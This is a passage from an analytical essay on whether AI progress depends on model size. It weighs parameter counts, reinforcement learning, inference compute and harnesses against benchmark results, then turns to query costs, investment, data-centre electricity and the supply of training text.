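| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
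| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

The largest model is also the best, by 11 points. Among the 64 pairs of models with different scores, the model with more total parameters scores higher in 48 (75%), and the model with more active parameters scores higher in 44 (69%). Picking at random would give 50%, so size is a useful but imperfect guide.

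Nearly all of that comes from models at the extremes of size. Eight of the twelve models have between 501 billion and 1.1 trillion total parameters, and among those the larger model scores higher in only 14 of 27 pairs, which is no better than chance. Mistral Large 4 has twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and scores seven points lower. Parameter counts would give a buyer almost no help in choosing between a 600-billion and a 900-billion-parameter model.

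Qwen3.8 27B, the smallest model, beats three models with 4 to 19 times as many total parameters. It needs less memory than those three, but it also needs more computation per token because it is a dense model and uses more parameters for each token than any of them.

The ranking has also changed quickly. In April 2026 the three best open-weight models had more than a trillion parameters each. By November Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only model of that size in the top five. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, ranked third among open-weight models, evidently ahead of the company's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro from earlier in the year. Smaller models also beat larger ones in 2025. Willison (2025) quotes test results from that August in which Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 64 and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 59.

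As with the six plots in the 2024 critique, the models in the table differ in data, method and date as well as size. Each comes from a different developer. Models from the same developer make a fairer comparison, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* includes two such pairs. It uses a different index, the Progress Index, on which the twelve listed entries score between 318 and 341:

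| Developer | Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion (95 billion active) | 318 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 180 billion (6 billion active) | 320 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, 753 billion (40 billion active) | 323 | GLM-5.3-Flash, 320 billion (18 billion active) | 319 |

Alibaba's two models are the most striking case against size in these figures. The larger one has 13 times as many total parameters and 16 times as many active ones, but scores slightly lower. The word "Next" in the smaller model's name suggests a newer design, in which case Alibaba made up for a very large difference in size with better methods. Z.ai's larger model scores higher than its smaller one, but by only four points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gains five points on the same index when it moves from high to maximum effort, so a difference in settings alone could explain Z.ai's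 gap.

A combined score can also hide important differences between models. Shrimpton's main evidence against large models is that DeepSeek V4 Pro made up an answer in 94% of the cases where it couldn't give a correct one, while GLM-5.2, with less than half as many parameters, did so in only 28%. He attributes the gap to size. But he also reports rates of 36% for Opus 4.8 and 86% for GPT-5.5. He estimates that these two models are in the same size range, and if so, something other than size must explain most of the difference between them.

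The rate also does not measure how many questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 20 correctly and 24 incorrectly, and declines the other 56, has a rate of 30%, although it gives more wrong answers and far fewer right ones.

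## Has scaling moved from model size to other uses of compute?

Developers can use more compute on a model without adding parameters. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. This helped GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5. Users can also let a finished model reason for longer or try a problem several times, and programmers can give it tools and software that tracks its work. These methods have all greatly improved results since 2024, but each depends on what the underlying model can already do.

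### Practising on problems with known answers

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Four are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. Each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The training program shifts the parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. It repeats this with thousands of problems. The method works without example solutions but needs a reliable way to check answers, which is why it suits mathematics and programming so well.

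The largest public study of the returns is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, M is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, it will solve about 24% of problems after 100 GPU-hours, 40% after 1,000, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase takes another 90,000 GPU-hours and adds about three points.

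Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They measured performance on 1,000 problems kept out of training. These came from the same collection as the training problems, so the results show less about how the model would do on other kinds of work.

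Even the best recipe levelled off at about 61%, below the test's limit of 100%, and the ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that can only do short runs may choose the wrong method unless it fits a curve like this.

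### What reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimated that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves a model about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which is the compute used for answering. He used two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a school mathematics contest. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 roughly fits this estimate, as the score rose from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

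Ord then asked how much more compute it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates, one from a study of board games, suggest that the same gain takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take 1,000,000 times more compute.

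One reason for such poor returns is that the model gets little information from each attempt. In pre-training, it gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that pre-training provides more than 10,000 times as much information per unit of compute.

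Reinforcement learning has still improved models for little extra compute, because developers started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the total compute, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total. Once it equals pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the whole run use 5.5 times as much compute. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which small increases in total compute would no longer bring such gains. Increasing Grok 4's compute a further millionfold would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres as large as the one that trained it.

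Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on company charts, and better methods can make the curve much steeper. Epoch notes that performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri and colleagues' recipe as with an older method, though they used far less compute than OpenAI. Ord's ratio comes entirely from the slope for reinforcement learning being half the slope for inference. If OpenAI has since doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, 100 times more of it would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference compute, and the penalty would disappear.

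The direction of Ord's result is more reliable than the number. Epoch agrees that inference compute often seems the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve given enough of it. OpenAI's models have improved greatly since Ord wrote, but their pre-training loss also fell in 2026, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning kept producing gains with little compute for longer than he expected.

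### Does practice add abilities?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new or just become more consistent. One way to tell is to compare how many problems it solves in one attempt with how many it solves at least once in many attempts.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another. With 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

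Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, often found this pattern when they trained two models, one with 12 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Success on one attempt usually rose, while success within 1,024 attempts fell, especially in mathematics. But the 14-billion-parameter model improved on both measures on BoxNet, a task it rarely solved before training. Its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

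They also compared the strategies in the 14-billion-parameter model's answers before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may still have been capable of those strategies, since one that it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training could produce both the gains and the losses without adding any strategies. Given many attempts, a model solves more problems if training makes rare but valid strategies more common, and fewer if training suppresses valid strategies that some problems need.

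Training in one subject also had unpredictable effects on others. On many tests outside mathematics, training on the same mathematics problems raised one model's score and lowered the other's.

### Ten cheap attempts or one expensive one

Generating an answer takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a 1,000-token answer, a model with 10 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations, and one with 100 billion needs about 2 × 10¹⁴. The smaller model can therefore make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one.

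If each of ten independent attempts has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the user needs to know which one. Choosing at random brings the success rate back to 20%, while a perfect checker keeps it at 89%. A checker that recognises every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in ten gives a success rate of about 69%, if the user takes the first answer it accepts. If the large model is right 60% of the time, it is less accurate than ten attempts with either checker, but much more accurate than ten attempts without one.

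The 89% figure also holds only if the small model is equally likely to solve every problem. If it always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its score stays at 20% after ten attempts.

In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with Code Llama, Meta's family of programming models. The 70-billion-parameter version used 10.4 times as much compute per answer as the 7-billion version, close to what the formula predicts, and took about 14 times as long. The researchers gave each model the same budget and counted a problem as solved if any of the model's programs passed all the tests. On two popular benchmarks, the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters beat the larger ones by up to 15%.

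On a harder benchmark, the 13-billion-parameter model still did well, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell slightly behind the larger models at higher compute budgets. Hassid and colleagues suggest that problems of a given difficulty may require a minimum model size.

Hassid and colleagues had an unusually good checker, because the tests that selected a program were the same ones that graded it. A programmer's own tests may miss mistakes. When they removed the tests and had language models rank the 7-billion-parameter model's programs, the chosen program was worse than a single answer from a larger model with the same compute budget.

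Developers can also train a separate model as the checker, but it may be unreliable on answers from a model it wasn't trained on. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tried to train a checker for Google's PaLM 2 on published ratings of GPT-4's solutions. PaLM 2 easily produced bad solutions that this checker rated highly, so they had to train one on PaLM 2's own solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes the same problem and recommends choosing a search method that suits the checker as well as the model and the question.

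Snell and colleagues also included pre-training in the comparison. They asked whether a developer should train a model 14 times larger, or keep the small one and use the compute saved to let it work longer on each answer. The formulas for training and inference compute show how much longer. If the model trains on X tokens and the large one would write Y tokens over its lifetime, the small one can use

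14 + 39 × X/Y

times as many tokens per answer for the same total compute. If Y is a tenth of X, that is 404 times as many. If Y equals X, it is 53 times, and if Y is ten times X, it is only 18. A model that few people use can therefore afford to work very hard on each question, while a popular one gets much less out of staying small.

Snell and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics by giving a small PaLM 2 model extra compute to revise its answers or use a checker to search among several. On questions it already solved some of the time, the small model could beat one 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, extra attempts helped very little, and more pre-training was a better use of compute.

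"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" got its best results by matching the method to the difficulty of the question. Easy questions tend to benefit from revising an answer, and hard ones from trying different approaches. This took about a quarter of the compute of picking the best of many answers. But the paper measured difficulty by sampling 2,048 answers to each question and didn't count that compute, so a real system would save less.

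### Reasoning for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes input for the next. The amount of computation per token is fixed, so writing more steps gives the model more computation for the problem. The steps also record partial results, and the model can correct earlier mistakes in later steps.

Ord concludes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the recent improvement came from using more compute when models answer. For example, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that was probably built from it. When both wrote answers of the same length, the newer model was only slightly better. It gained much more from its ability to use answers about 30 times as long. On that evidence, reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching the model to use a long chain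 of reasoning.

The user pays for those extra tokens with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI accepts this but thinks the burden is temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold.

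Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability added. The correct answer was always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five irrelevant statements. In their written reasoning, the models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

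The fall for DeepSeek R1 is more dramatic, but it is weaker evidence that extra reasoning does harm. It appeared only when Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to reason and then compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. A model that is already confused may write more, so the confusion could be causing the length. Claude Opus 4 also got worse when they asked it to reason for longer, which is better evidence.

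Gema and colleagues designed these questions to find failures. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning, and it declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse. So the results don't show that long reasoning is generally harmful, though a user who always picks the longest setting may sometimes pay more for a worse answer.

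### Long tasks

Agents can work on a programming or research task for hours, testing and revising their work. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how much ten models gained from additional time on 71 such tasks, including speeding up software and proving theorems. The average score rose from 38.3 out of 100 at an early checkpoint to 44.9 at the end of the run, after 2.5 to 3 times as much time.

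The gains came from fewer and fewer models. On a typical task, 83% of the models improved in the first interval measured, but only 48% did in the last. The scores record the best result so far, so they can't fall. A model that makes its work worse late in a run has the same flat score as one that has stopped improving, so the average may make long runs look slightly better than they are.

How much a model gained from more time depended on what it could already do. Zheng and colleagues summarised each model's abilities from its scores on 29 other benchmarks, then used this summary to describe the model's starting performance and how quickly it improved. Two models could start at the same level and improve at different rates, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics. In systems and software engineering, programming skill was more closely related to a high final score, while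 scientific reasoning was more closely related to continued improvement.

Only four or five models had complete results in each category, so these relationships may not hold for other models. They also concern benchmark scores, not parameter counts, so a small, well-trained model could have the abilities that make more time worthwhile.

Stopping some runs early can save time with little loss in score. Zheng and colleagues replayed old runs with a rule that estimated after each interval whether more time was likely to be worthwhile. The rule saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by 2.4% on one set of tasks and 3.3% on the other.

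### Tools and surrounding software

The software around a model, often called a harness, passes it information, carries out the actions it chooses and controls what stays in its record of earlier work. It can also give the model tools, such as a calculator. A model may need hundreds of tokens to multiply two long numbers and still get the answer wrong, whereas a calculator gives the exact answer with almost no compute.

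ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize runs, is a collection of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores depend on how few moves the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize published results for Astra with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model select notes to carry forward. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

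| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's context management, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort with the standard harness. It also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved both ways, so this gain didn't come from using more compute. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been losing its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each time.

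The same two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. That is still far short of Astra's result, though Astra played a different set of games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, so the newer model was still much better.

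ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models because it tests them all the same way. The other figure is probably more useful for judging what a product can do, because users get the model and its software together.

In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. The programs gave Astra additional computation, and an ordinary program can search a maze with far less arithmetic than a language model needs to describe the routes. Astra still had to work out the rules before it could write the programs.

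### Do small models gain as much?

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, about 15% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a right answer. If its chance is 0.01%, only about 0.16% will. The model learns nothing from the other groups because every attempt in them gets the same score. A larger model that starts with a better chance can therefore learn more from the same number of attempts.

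Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), concludes from this that model scale is the most effective of the four ways of using more compute that Khatri and colleagues tested. That conclusion rests on two models that differ in design and pre-training as well as size, and the one-sixth figure excludes pre-training compute.

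Small models can still gain a lot from reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model match larger ones on some benchmarks. But a gap remains when all the models can reason. Laber and colleagues tested five reasoning models that could all write long chains of steps, and the largest still handled much longer lists than the smallest. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size will never have strong general abilities as agents, however developers train them, but it doesn't specify that size.

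### Less faith in parameters, more in compute

A model with a fixed number of parameters improved from 20% to 80% on AIME by using 100 times as much inference compute. If "bigger" means more parameters, this result refutes the claim that progress requires bigger models. But it is also what we should expect from Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which recommended search and learning, so people who believe in compute more generally can claim the same result as a success.

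The second reading fits most of the evidence better, but it also needs qualifying. Extra attempts help little without a good checker, and by the end of the long tasks about half the models gained nothing from more time. Changing the harness helped Astra more than any increase in reasoning effort did, and it reduced the number of tokens. This improvement in method supports critics who say compute gets too much of the credit.

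Model size still matters because a better base model gains more from these other uses of compute. A developer with a small model and little reinforcement learning should probably start by adding more reinforcement learning, which takes little compute at that stage. Once performance levels off, even ten times as much training of this kind will add very little. Khatri and colleagues raised the level at which performance plateaus through changes that included better methods, longer answers and a larger model.

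## Can the growth of AI compute be sustained, and who bears its costs?

Developers can now improve a model without adding parameters, but reinforcement learning and long reasoning still take chips, electricity and money. In their 2024 critique, Varoquaux and colleagues argued that the race for scale was unaffordable, that it relied on data nobody could check, and that it left a few companies in control of AI. Much of this can now be tested against what has happened since.

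### Does each query cost more?

The critique includes a chart in which the price of a single query rises over two decades, despite better hardware. Developers often don't report what a model costs to run, so Varoquaux and colleagues used statistics to estimate the missing values, as they did with model sizes. They granted that a query gets cheaper if the model stays the same size, but expected companies to use larger models and build them into more products.

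Whether queries cost more depends on whether users keep to the same standard of performance or move to a higher one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, separated the two cases. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. This gives the cost of the whole test, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

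| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost for a given score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| School mathematics contest (mock AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the software result, based on 13 data points, is compatible with no progress. The other two results are clear. On the science questions, the cost fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

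Over the same period, the cost of completing a benchmark with whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, though the sample has only five to seven record-holders for each benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Suppose an insurer pays $1,000 a month for a model that reads claim forms well enough. If the cost of that ability falls fivefold a year, the insurer will pay $40 a month after two years. A law firm that starts with the same bill but always wants the best model will pay $9,000 a month by then, even at the lowest estimated increase. The critique therefore holds for the law firm but not for the insurer. The law firm's bill grows partly because the models reason for longer, so the bill doesn't measure model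 size.

Some of the progress on benchmarks disappears when price is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the best-value models, the odds of a right answer on the science questions grew about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold after adjusting for cost. The adjustment made less difference on mathematics and software, and none among the seven record-holders, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

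Competition probably explains part of the fall in prices. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so providers can't charge much more for it than the computation costs. The cost of achieving a given mathematics score fell only 4.7-fold a year among open-weight models, compared with 11.7-fold among all models. Companies can cut their profit margins only so far, so the faster rate is unlikely to last.

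### Money and power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, follows AI spending because data centres use so much electricity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026, to roughly $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production.

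In 2024 it was reasonable to ask whether customers would ever pay for this growth in compute. Varoquaux and colleagues pointed to an estimated loss of $5 billion at OpenAI that year. They also cited the travel company Booking.com, where better predictions eventually stopped adding value for the business. Demand has since grown very quickly. The IEA says that the main model providers reported five times as much revenue as a year earlier and three times as many active users.

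Revenue can grow faster than investment and still be far too small. Suppose AI companies earn $1 for every $10 they invest. If revenue grows fivefold and investment grows by 75% over the next year, they will earn $1 for every $3.50 they invest. Revenue would need more than one additional year of such growth to match investment. Even then, revenue isn't profit, because companies spend money to produce every answer. The evidence has weakened the claim that AI has no workable business model, but it doesn't show that investments of this size will pay off.

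Technology companies can no longer pay for all of the growth in AI compute from their own funds, so they also raise money from lenders and shareholders, who now carry part of the risk. If these investors lose confidence, data center construction could slow even while the models keep improving.

Physical limits may slow growth sooner. Data centres wait for grid connections and electrical equipment. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. By that year, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Some American developers plan to generate electricity on site from natural gas. Because gas plants can fail or need maintenance, these developers would have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they use. Turbine orders had already jumped by 70% in 2025.

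Training compute has grown much faster than the supply of electricity. The IEA expects AI data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If chips also do 40% more arithmetic per unit of electricity each year, those data centres could do about 16 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025. But if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would need 1,024 times as much. The largest run would then have to take 64 times its present share of all AI computation. Even if AI data centres' electricity use kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, that share would have to grow 25-fold.

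A developer whose largest run uses a small share of its compute today could sustain some of this growth by giving the run more chips or running it for longer. Once that share reaches 100%, training compute can grow only as fast as electricity supply and chip efficiency allow. This is a better argument against indefinite scaling than the critique's argument about memory, because it doesn't depend on whether parameter counts keep rising.

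### The forecast of 1,000 terawatt-hours

Varoquaux and colleagues cited an IEA forecast that data centres and AI would use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2026, about as much as Japan. The IEA's figure for 2025, 485 TWh, measures something different, so the gap between the two doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

The original forecast combined data centres, AI and cryptocurrency, according to the passage reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). News coverage such as The Star's *Electricity demand at data centres seen doubling in three years* (2024) also listed all three. The forecast was a wide range, with 1,000 TWh near the top.

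| Year | What the IEA counted | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Data centres, AI and cryptocurrency | 460 |
| 2022 | Cryptocurrency alone | 110 |
| 2022, later estimate | Data centres | 240 to 340 |
| 2024 | Data centres | 415 |
| 2025 | Data centres | 485 |
| 2026, as forecast in January 2024 | Data centres, AI and cryptocurrency | 620 to 1,050, with a central case just over 800 |
| 2026, as forecast in January 2024 | Cryptocurrency alone | 160 |
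| 2030, as projected in 2026 | Data centres | 950 |

The later estimate for 2022, reported in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*, excludes cryptocurrency and data networks. The 485 TWh for 2025 almost certainly excludes cryptocurrency too. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* defines a data centre's electricity use as that of its servers, storage, networking equipment, cooling and other infrastructure. The total was 415 TWh in 2024, after growing by about 12% a year. Counting back at that rate gives about 330 TWh for 2022, which is within the range that excludes cryptocurrency and far below 460 TWh.

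The IEA's central forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2026, excluding cryptocurrency, was about 640 TWh. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the same growth in 2026 would bring their use to about 570 TWh. The forecast would then be about 13% too high, partly because its starting figure for 2022 was too high. It implied growth of 83% in four years, and actual growth would be a little over 70%. So the IEA was roughly right, and the critique quoted the wrong end of its range. The agency now expects data centres to approach 1,000 TWh around 2030.

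Data centres' electricity use is also spread unevenly across countries. They used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the IEA, but 45% of that was in the United States. Oil & Gas 360, citing IEA figures, reported that data centres accounted for half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025. In Ireland, they used 17% of the country's electricity in 2022.

Whether other customers pay for this growth depends on the grid and on how data centres are charged. The IEA notes that new demand can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity, because it spreads fixed costs over more sales, but can raise them on a tight grid that needs new power plants and lines. Data centres also tend to ask for larger connections than they need at first. Suppose a utility builds lines for a data centre that asks for 500 megawatts and then uses 200. If the company pays only for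 the electricity it uses, households may have to cover much of the cost of the lines. If it has to pay for the capacity it reserved, they don't. Regulators can choose between these rules, so the effect on household bills is partly a political decision.

### Energy per answer and the rebound effect

Varoquaux and colleagues cite studies in which training a large language model emitted up to 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They estimate that running a model for ten million users a day takes more energy within a few weeks than training it did.

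They also argue that general-purpose models waste energy on narrow tasks. They cite a 2024 study in which Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell measured the electricity 88 models used on ten kinds of task. A thousand queries took about 0.002 kilowatt-hours for sorting text into categories, 0.047 for generating text and 2.9 for generating images. On several tasks, general-purpose models used far more energy than specialised ones with about the same number of parameters.

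That last result supports the critique's advice to use specialised models, but it weakens the case that size is to blame. A specialised model can label a film review "positive" after processing it once, while a generative model with the same number of parameters does more computation because it writes its answer token by token.

The energy needed for a simple AI answer has fallen sharply since January 2024, when the IEA put a ChatGPT request at 2.9 watt-hours and an ordinary Google search at 0.3. The IEA calculated then that adding AI to every search would take almost 10 TWh a year. In 2026 it estimated that replacing all searches with simple AI queries would take less than 4 TWh. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps took 0.24 watt-hours. At nine billion searches a day, the number the IEA used in 2024, that would be about 0.8 TWh a year.

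Google's figure is the median for text prompts, so it is a poor guide to total energy use. The IEA estimates that generating video, reasoning at length and carrying out agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If one prompt in a hundred used a thousand times as much energy as each of the others, the average would be about 2.6 watt-hours, eleven times the median.

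AI's electricity use seems to illustrate the rebound effect, which the critique calls the Jevons paradox. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures apply to the same kind of work, data centres did at least 15 times as much of it in 2025 as in 2024.

But rising use doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise. If halving the energy and price of an answer leads people to ask for 50% more answers, total energy use falls by a quarter. If they ask for three times as many, it rises by half. To tell which is closer to what happened, we would need to know how much people would have used AI if it had become cheaper and nothing else had changed. But the models also improved, companies built them into more products, and the number of users tripled. The critique's example, AlexNet, has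 the same problem. Researchers bought more graphics chips after 2012 partly because they were cheap for the purpose, but also because neural networks had started to win contests.

Efficiency gains have clearly not reduced AI's total electricity use, and they may have increased it. A strong rebound effect would also weaken the case that Varoquaux and colleagues make for small models, which they recommend partly to save resources. A model small enough to run on a phone can also run on a refrigerator, and they mention that companies are already putting chatbots in refrigerators. If they are right about the rebound, small models will save energy only if something else, such as a price on carbon or a limit on total use, keeps people from using many more of them.

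### The supply of text and the problem of checking it

The supply of text is harder to expand than the supply of power, because developers can't quickly get people to write more. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. The true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. They expected developers to train on about that much text sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

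The Chinchilla ratio gives a rough check. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take

6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is about 700 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model from 2024. If compute grew fourfold every year, a developer would reach that level in a little under five years, around 2029.

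Training small models for longer uses up the text much sooner. At the 1,875 tokens per parameter that Meta used for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with only 160 billion parameters. Training that model would take about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than eight times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. If text runs short before compute does, training a larger model is one of the few ways to use the extra compute in pre-training.

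Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text that models write. As with reinforcement learning, this works best when a program can check the result, as it can in mathematics but not in an account of what caused a war. If a model generates a plausible but false cause and the next model trains on it, the mistake is likely to survive. Synthetic data can therefore relieve the shortage much more in some subjects than in others, and we don't know how far skill in subjects where answers can be checked carries over to the others.

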